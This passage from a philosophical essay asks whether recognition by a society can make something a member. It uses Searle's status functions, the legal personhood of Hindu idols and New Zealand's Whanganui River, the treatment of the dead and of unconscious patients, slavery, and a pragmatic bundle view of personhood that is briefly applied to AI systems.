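| Bumblebee that learned to open the box | Yes, if other bees learn from it | No | No |
| Program in the network game | No | Yes | No |
| Agent in the naming game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parrot at the inn | Yes, if others learn the tune from it | No | No |
| Zombie villager | Yes | Yes, if others take up something he adds | Yes, unless understanding or caring has to be felt |

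The entries for the naming agents describe what they did in that game, and a language model that can give reasons for what it writes might do better in another setting. The zombie's entry in the last column depends on the same disputes as the question of his responsibility. Anyone who agrees with Semler that a being can understand and respond to reasons without feeling anything should readily accept him as a member, while anyone who agrees with Véliz that reasons have to be felt will probably say that he only imitates one.

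The first of these views seems more plausible for the last verse, because the custom's requirements are public. The zombie knows who may sit, he can explain why, and he was right when the woman was wrong. The view is less plausible for a practice whose purpose is to share a feeling. If the villagers met once a year to sit in silence and feel their grief together, he could sit still for the hour without doing what they had come to do.

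Being answerable to norms can't be the only way to belong, since the villagers count a newborn as one of their own long before anyone can correct her. But it explains why they would be so angry if they discovered that the zombie's brother was alive and well. They don't hold the parrot to the same norms, so they would never ask it to apologise for squawking through the last verse every year.

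## Can a society make something a member by treating it as one?

Villagers treat a newborn as one of them without asking whether she qualifies. Her parents name her, the neighbours come to see her, and she has a place at the harvest supper. If this treatment is enough to make her a member, a society could perhaps do the same for something that will never feel anything.

The American philosopher John Searle gives an account of how treating things in a certain way can change what they are. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he contrasts a pocket knife, which works because of its physical structure, with a twenty-euro note, which works only because people collectively accept that it counts as money. Searle calls the note's function a status function, and gives the general form of such functions as "X counts as Y in context C".

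A status brings rights, duties and permissions, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. If you have promised to give a talk, you have a reason to get out of bed even if you would rather stay there. One status can support another. Certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, the promise as a contract and the contract as a marriage. People don't always need a formal procedure to create a status. If a group won't decide anything until Sally arrives, its members have made Sally the boss. Nor do people need an existing object to give the status to, since the founders of a corporation create it by declaring that it exists.

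On Searle's account, a thing can have a status without feeling anything, although he assumes that the people who accept the status are conscious. But such a status might amount to little. When a central bank withdraws a banknote, the note loses all its powers, and nobody has wronged it. We need cases in which people treat something as an owner, a litigant or a relative, and not just as a useful token.

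### The will of the idol

Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy man in Calcutta, consecrated an idol in his house before he died in 1846. By 1917 the three sons of his adopted son were taking turns looking after it for a year each. One of them wanted to move it to his own house for his year, as he had done before. A brother objected that a deed their father signed in 1888 forbade this. The dispute reached the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for India.

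In the lower court, a lawyer had argued that the family's idols were property, and that the brothers' father could have thrown them into the river. Shaw (1925) rejected this argument in the Privy Council's judgment in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*. He called a Hindu idol a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued. Its custodian, or *shebait*, has powers like those of someone managing a child's estate. Shaw held that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected", and that the idol expresses its will through its guardian. But only the brothers had argued the case, and each had his own interests. The Privy Council therefore sent the case back to Calcutta and asked the court there to appoint a disinterested person to speak for the idol. It also wanted the women of the family to take part, since they had a right to worship the idol but no say in managing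 it.

The comparison with a child is imperfect. A guardian who gambles away a child's inheritance has harmed the child even if nobody finds out. It is less clear how a shebait could be mistaken about what an idol wants. Shaw required only that the shebait's decisions be consistent with reverent and proper worship by the family, so in practice the idol's will is whatever a conscientious worshipper would choose for it.

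The Supreme Court of India (2019) examined what this legal personality attaches to when it decided who owned a site in Ayodhya. Many Hindus believe the god Ram was born there, and a mosque stood on the site until a crowd destroyed it in 1992. The deity himself was one of the claimants, under the name Bhagwan Sri Ram Virajman.

The Supreme Court of India concluded that when the law treats an idol as a person, it personifies the donor's "pious purpose", which is usually that the worship should continue. The idol is the physical form of that purpose. The court distinguished this legal person from God, citing an English case about a stolen bronze of Shiva. If all temple land belonged to the one Supreme Being, a lawsuit between two temples would have the same person suing himself. The legal person is also distinct from the piece of stone or metal. In a 1914 case, a flood had washed away an idol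 and its custodians refused to worship the replacement, but the judges in Calcutta held that the endowment had survived. In another case, a man left property for the worship of an idol that was not consecrated until four years after his death, and the gift was still valid.

A deity can therefore own land, cash and jewels, owe income tax, and go to court with a human's help. The judges acknowledged that all this is for the benefit of the worshippers, so the deity's standing is clearly derivative. They cited a Madras judge who observed in 1904 that the courts could just as well have made the congregation the legal person. The courts chose the idol because people already spoke of it as one.

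The devotees bring the deity fresh flowers, change his clothes, offer him food and put him to rest, as a servant would for the master of a house. They believe they are serving a god who is present in the image, not preserving a dead donor's purpose. The court checked that they held this belief in good faith but declined to judge whether it was true.

A sentientist can accept either the devotees' account of the deity or the court's. If the devotees are right, the deity does have experience, since a god who hears prayers is presumably aware of them, and many Hindu philosophers describe ultimate reality as consciousness itself. If the court's secular account is the whole truth, the deity feels nothing, and its standing is only derivative.

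A second claimant in the Ayodhya case was the land. Lawyers for the Hindu side argued that the birthplace was a deity that had revealed itself without human help. They compared it to the temple at Chidambaram, where a curtain opens to show worshippers an empty space. The Supreme Court of India recognised the deity Ram as a legal person, but not the land. Nobody had dedicated the land, and devotees might disagree about where it ended. Most importantly, nobody can own or divide a person, so recognising the land as one would have ended the Muslim claim to it because of what other people believed. The court eventually awarded the title to Ram, as Supreme Court Observer's *Ayodhya Title Dispute* records, but only after treating the land as property that either side could own.

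### "I am the River and the River is me"

The Māori peoples, or *iwi*, of the Whanganui River on New Zealand's North Island had fought for recognition of their relationship with the river since the 1870s, according to the NZ Herald. The explanatory note to Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* lists some of their grievances against the Crown, including the removal of minerals from the river and the diversion of its headwaters to generate electricity. The settlement made the river a legal person, which Kelly (2020) describes as the first time any country had done this for a river.

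New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gives the Whanganui River "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person" and ownership of the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown. Two people, who together hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, serve as the river's "human face". The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. They must act in the river's interests, can take part in official decisions that affect it, and are responsible for its liabilities. They also administer a $30 million fund for its health. The Whanganui Chronicle reported that the first two, Dame Tariana Turia and the tribal historian Turama Hawira, took office at a ceremony before dawn.

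The river's rights are narrower than they sound. Parliament left existing private property rights unchanged and said that the law generally creates no rights in water, fish or plants. So the river owns much of its bed but gained no general claim to the water flowing over it.

Parliament also wrote the Māori saying "I am the River and the River is me" into the law. For the iwi, the river is an ancestor. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an idea from the philosopher Matthias Kramm. The river has already done its part by shaping the lives of its people for generations, and they look after it in return. The deed of settlement, *Ruruku Whakatupua Te Mana o Te Awa Tupua*, similarly describes a natural law that binds the people and the river to each other.

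Parliament recognised the river as "an indivisible and living whole" in one section of the Act and declared it a legal person in another. The difference matters to the iwi because, on their account, only its legal personhood was new in 2017. Searle's formula describes that legal change well, but the iwi don't think the river became their ancestor because they agreed to count it as one.

To test whether the river's standing is derivative, suppose that everyone had left the valley, nothing lived in the water, and a distant company drained it. On the secular account, the company would wrong no one. A member of the iwi could reply that a debt to an ancestor doesn't lapse when the descendants move away. She could also reject the thought experiment, because it assumes that the river would still be the same river without the people.

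Her second reply has some force. You look after your grandmother because she is yours, not because she is useful or has passed a test for moral status. But a stranger must not hurt her either, and his duty can't come from being her grandchild. It is harder to say what a stranger owes the river. The most obvious answer is that he should leave it alone out of respect for the iwi. That is a good reason, but it makes the river's claim on him depend on theirs.

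### Relations before properties

The anthropologist Webb Keane collects many such cases in *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025), including hunters who say that their prey gives itself to them and that they owe it respect in return, and families who talk to a relative on life support. He is especially interested in how people address something as "you" and take what it does as a reply. Keane mainly describes how people live with other beings, and his cases don't show that prey consents to being killed. But they do show that something can become a member of a society through everyday treatment, without a formal decision. The Mullicks dressed and fed their idol every day, and children grew up in a house where everybody did so, though the family never voted that the idol counted as a person.

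The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue that a being's moral standing arises from how we relate to it. Most philosophers instead decide which properties matter, such as sentience or reason, and then ask which beings have them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that nobody agrees on the list and that we can't observe another being's experience directly. They also think that we respond to an animal or a machine first, and only afterwards look for properties that would justify the response. For example, people who have named an animal often find that they can no longer eat it.

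This is good psychology, but naming an animal doesn't raise its moral status. Suppose a farmer's daughter names one piglet and never meets its sister in the next pen. Naming it may give her a special duty to that piglet, but its sister would suffer just as much from neglect.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can answer that the sister lacks standing only in the sense that nobody has responded to her yet, and that people should stay open to doing so. That seems right. But if people should be more open to the piglet than to the bucket beside it, something about the piglet must explain why.

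### The dead and those who will never wake

People have closer ties to the dead than to most rivers. In Toraja, in the highlands of Sulawesi, Indonesia, some families keep a dead relative at home for months or years before the funeral. They say she is sick, talk to her and bring her meals. In England, people would treat her as a corpse within minutes of her death, and her family couldn't sue anyone for libelling her, but her executor would still have to carry out her will.

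A sentientist can explain much of what people owe the dead by what the dead wanted while they were alive. A Torajan woman who brought food to her own dead mother presumably expected her children to do the same for her. If they neglect her, they fail someone who once cared about being treated this way. The dead are therefore a weaker example of membership by recognition than they seem, although the details of what people owe them depend on custom.

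Permanently unconscious patients are a harder case, because the law can count them as full members. Tony Bland was crushed in the Hillsborough football stadium disaster in 1989 and never regained consciousness. In 1993, the House of Lords allowed his doctors to stop feeding him through a tube. Lord Mustill, one of the judges, said that Bland had "no best interests of any kind". Yet the judges held that a doctor who gave Bland a lethal injection would be guilty of murder, just as if Bland had been conscious.

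Societies disagree about where this membership ends. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead because her whole brain had stopped working, although a ventilator kept her heart beating. Her family took her to New Jersey, where the law doesn't let doctors declare death on this basis if doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. She remained legally alive in New Jersey, though legally dead in California, for more than four years, until her heart stopped in 2018.

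The change in Jahi's legal status when she crossed a state line seems to fit the formula "X counts as Y in context C". But her mother thought that California had made a mistake, not that the move had brought her daughter back to life. A neurologist who watched videos of Jahi later argued that she had sometimes responded to her mother's voice. If he was right, California's doctors needed to reconsider their assessment of her condition, not only the convention they used to define death.

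### Taking personhood apart

Leibo and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical reasons. They think arguing about who is *really* a person is a waste of time. The items in the bundle needn't go together, an idea they take from research on property, which showed that someone can have the right to use land without the right to sell it. Similarly, a community could make something liable to sanctions without giving it a vote.

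Leibo and colleagues give the example of a ship that damages a harbour while its owner lives abroad. The harbour can sue the ship itself, and a court can have it seized and sold to pay for the damage. Nobody thinks the ship did anything on purpose. The law treats it as a defendant because it is in port and its owner isn't. They suggest that courts could treat an AI system the same way if it earns enough to pay for its own computers and keeps running after its owner dies. Unlike the river, towards which others have responsibilities, the ship mostly has responsibilities of its own.

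The Supreme Court of India similarly said that becoming a legal person doesn't automatically bring a full set of rights, and that the rights should go no further than the reason for granting them. So the law can treat a company, an idol or a ship as more than a mere thing without treating it as a human being.

But the Indian judges were talking about *legal* persons, and they said that the benefits ultimately go to human beings. Leibo and colleagues think a community confers every kind of personhood, including moral personhood, so the distinction between natural and legal persons partly disappears. This broader claim is much harder to accept, because communities have also refused to confer moral personhood.

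### What a slave society gets wrong

In a passage quoted by the Supreme Court of India, the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound recalls that a slave in early Roman law was a thing and not a person. In the French colonies, slaves became legal persons by a statute of 23 April 1833. The statute changed what a court would say about a planter in Martinique whipping an enslaved man, but the whipping wronged the man whether it happened before or after the statute. Recognition therefore can't be what creates moral standing. If it were, a whipping on 22 April would have done him no wrong, while the same whipping a few days later might have.

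Searle says that human rights are status functions, and that simply being human is enough to have them. *Restructuring Searle’s Making the Social World* objects that this can't explain how people have human rights even when nobody recognises them. Searle does think we can justify recognising such rights by combining a theory of human nature with a theory of what is valuable. For example, people should have a right to free speech because speaking is essential to a full human life. A slave society therefore had good reasons to recognise its slaves' rights, but ignored those reasons. Recognition later gave the slaves rights they could enforce, but the reasons for those rights were facts about the slaves that already held.

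Leibo and colleagues could answer differently. They think that to call a norm moral is to claim that it is exceptionally important and applies very widely, perhaps to everyone. So an abolitionist can condemn slavery everywhere, including in societies that accept it. But a slaveholder can insist just as firmly that slaves are property. If neither is describing a fact, we have to ask whose way of talking is more useful, and slavery was very useful to slaveholders. Requiring a way of talking to be useful to everyone it affects would mean counting the slaves' interests before the community has agreed to count them.

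It also matters who counts as "society". Slaves named their children, married, buried their dead, and recognised one another as people throughout. Only their masters refused to recognise them. Any theory that relies on collective acceptance needs to account for this, because what passes for everyone's acceptance is often that of the people in charge. But this doesn't fully answer the objection. A captive alone on a ship whose crew all regard him as cargo has nobody to recognise him, and the crew still wrong him.

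Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could reply that looking for the right properties has done more harm than relying on relations. Aristotle, for instance, defended slavery by claiming that some people lacked the ability to deliberate. But the natural response to Aristotle is that he was wrong about those people. Gunkel, who draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, could instead say that the slave's face made a demand that his owner refused to recognize. But then the demand existed even though the owner didn't recognize it, and we still need to know why a man's face makes such a demand and a statue's doesn't.

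### Adding members without removing any

A mixed view avoids the worst of these problems by letting recognition add members but not remove anyone who can suffer. The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren defended something close to it in *Moral Status* (1997). She thought no single property settles what we owe a being. In her view, we must not be cruel to anything that can suffer, and moral agents have full rights, but within the limits set by such principles we should also respect the moral status that other people attribute to things. On this view, a visitor who doesn't believe in the Mullicks' god should still treat the idol with respect.

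There is a reason for the asymmetry. An idol's place in a family's house depends only on the family's regard for it. But when a planter declares that a man is a thing, the man is still hurt and afraid, so the declaration takes away his protection without removing the reason for it.

The table shows what each view implies about three cases. In the third case, the villagers discover that their zombie neighbour feels nothing and vote to drive him out.

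| | Can the slave's owner wrong him? | Can the idol be a member? | Does the vote wrong the zombie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only recognition counts | No | Yes | No |
| Only the capacity to suffer counts | Yes | Only for other people's sake | No |
| Recognition can't remove beings that can suffer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recognition can't remove beings that can suffer or moral agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

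The last row is closest to Warren's view, if she would accept that the zombie is a moral agent. Anyone who thinks that a being with Rawls's two moral powers is owed fair terms should prefer it too. The zombie sang at the supper for years and kept the village's rules, so it seems unfair that his neighbours could vote to end his membership.

Neither version of the mixed view protects Tony Bland in the same way. He could no longer suffer or act, so neither would have required his society to keep counting patients like him as members. Some people will find this unacceptable and add that all living humans are members, whatever their condition. Others will say that the judges had reason enough to protect him because of his family and what he would have wanted before the accident.

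Adding a member can also leave other people worse off. The family next door to the Mullicks loses nothing if the idol has a room and an income. But if the land at Ayodhya had become a person, people who didn't share the faith would have lost any chance of owning it. New Zealand's Parliament avoided a similar problem by preserving existing property rights when it recognised the river. So a group can treat whatever it likes as a member in its own affairs, but it needs a better reason than its own belief before it makes outsiders give something up for that member.
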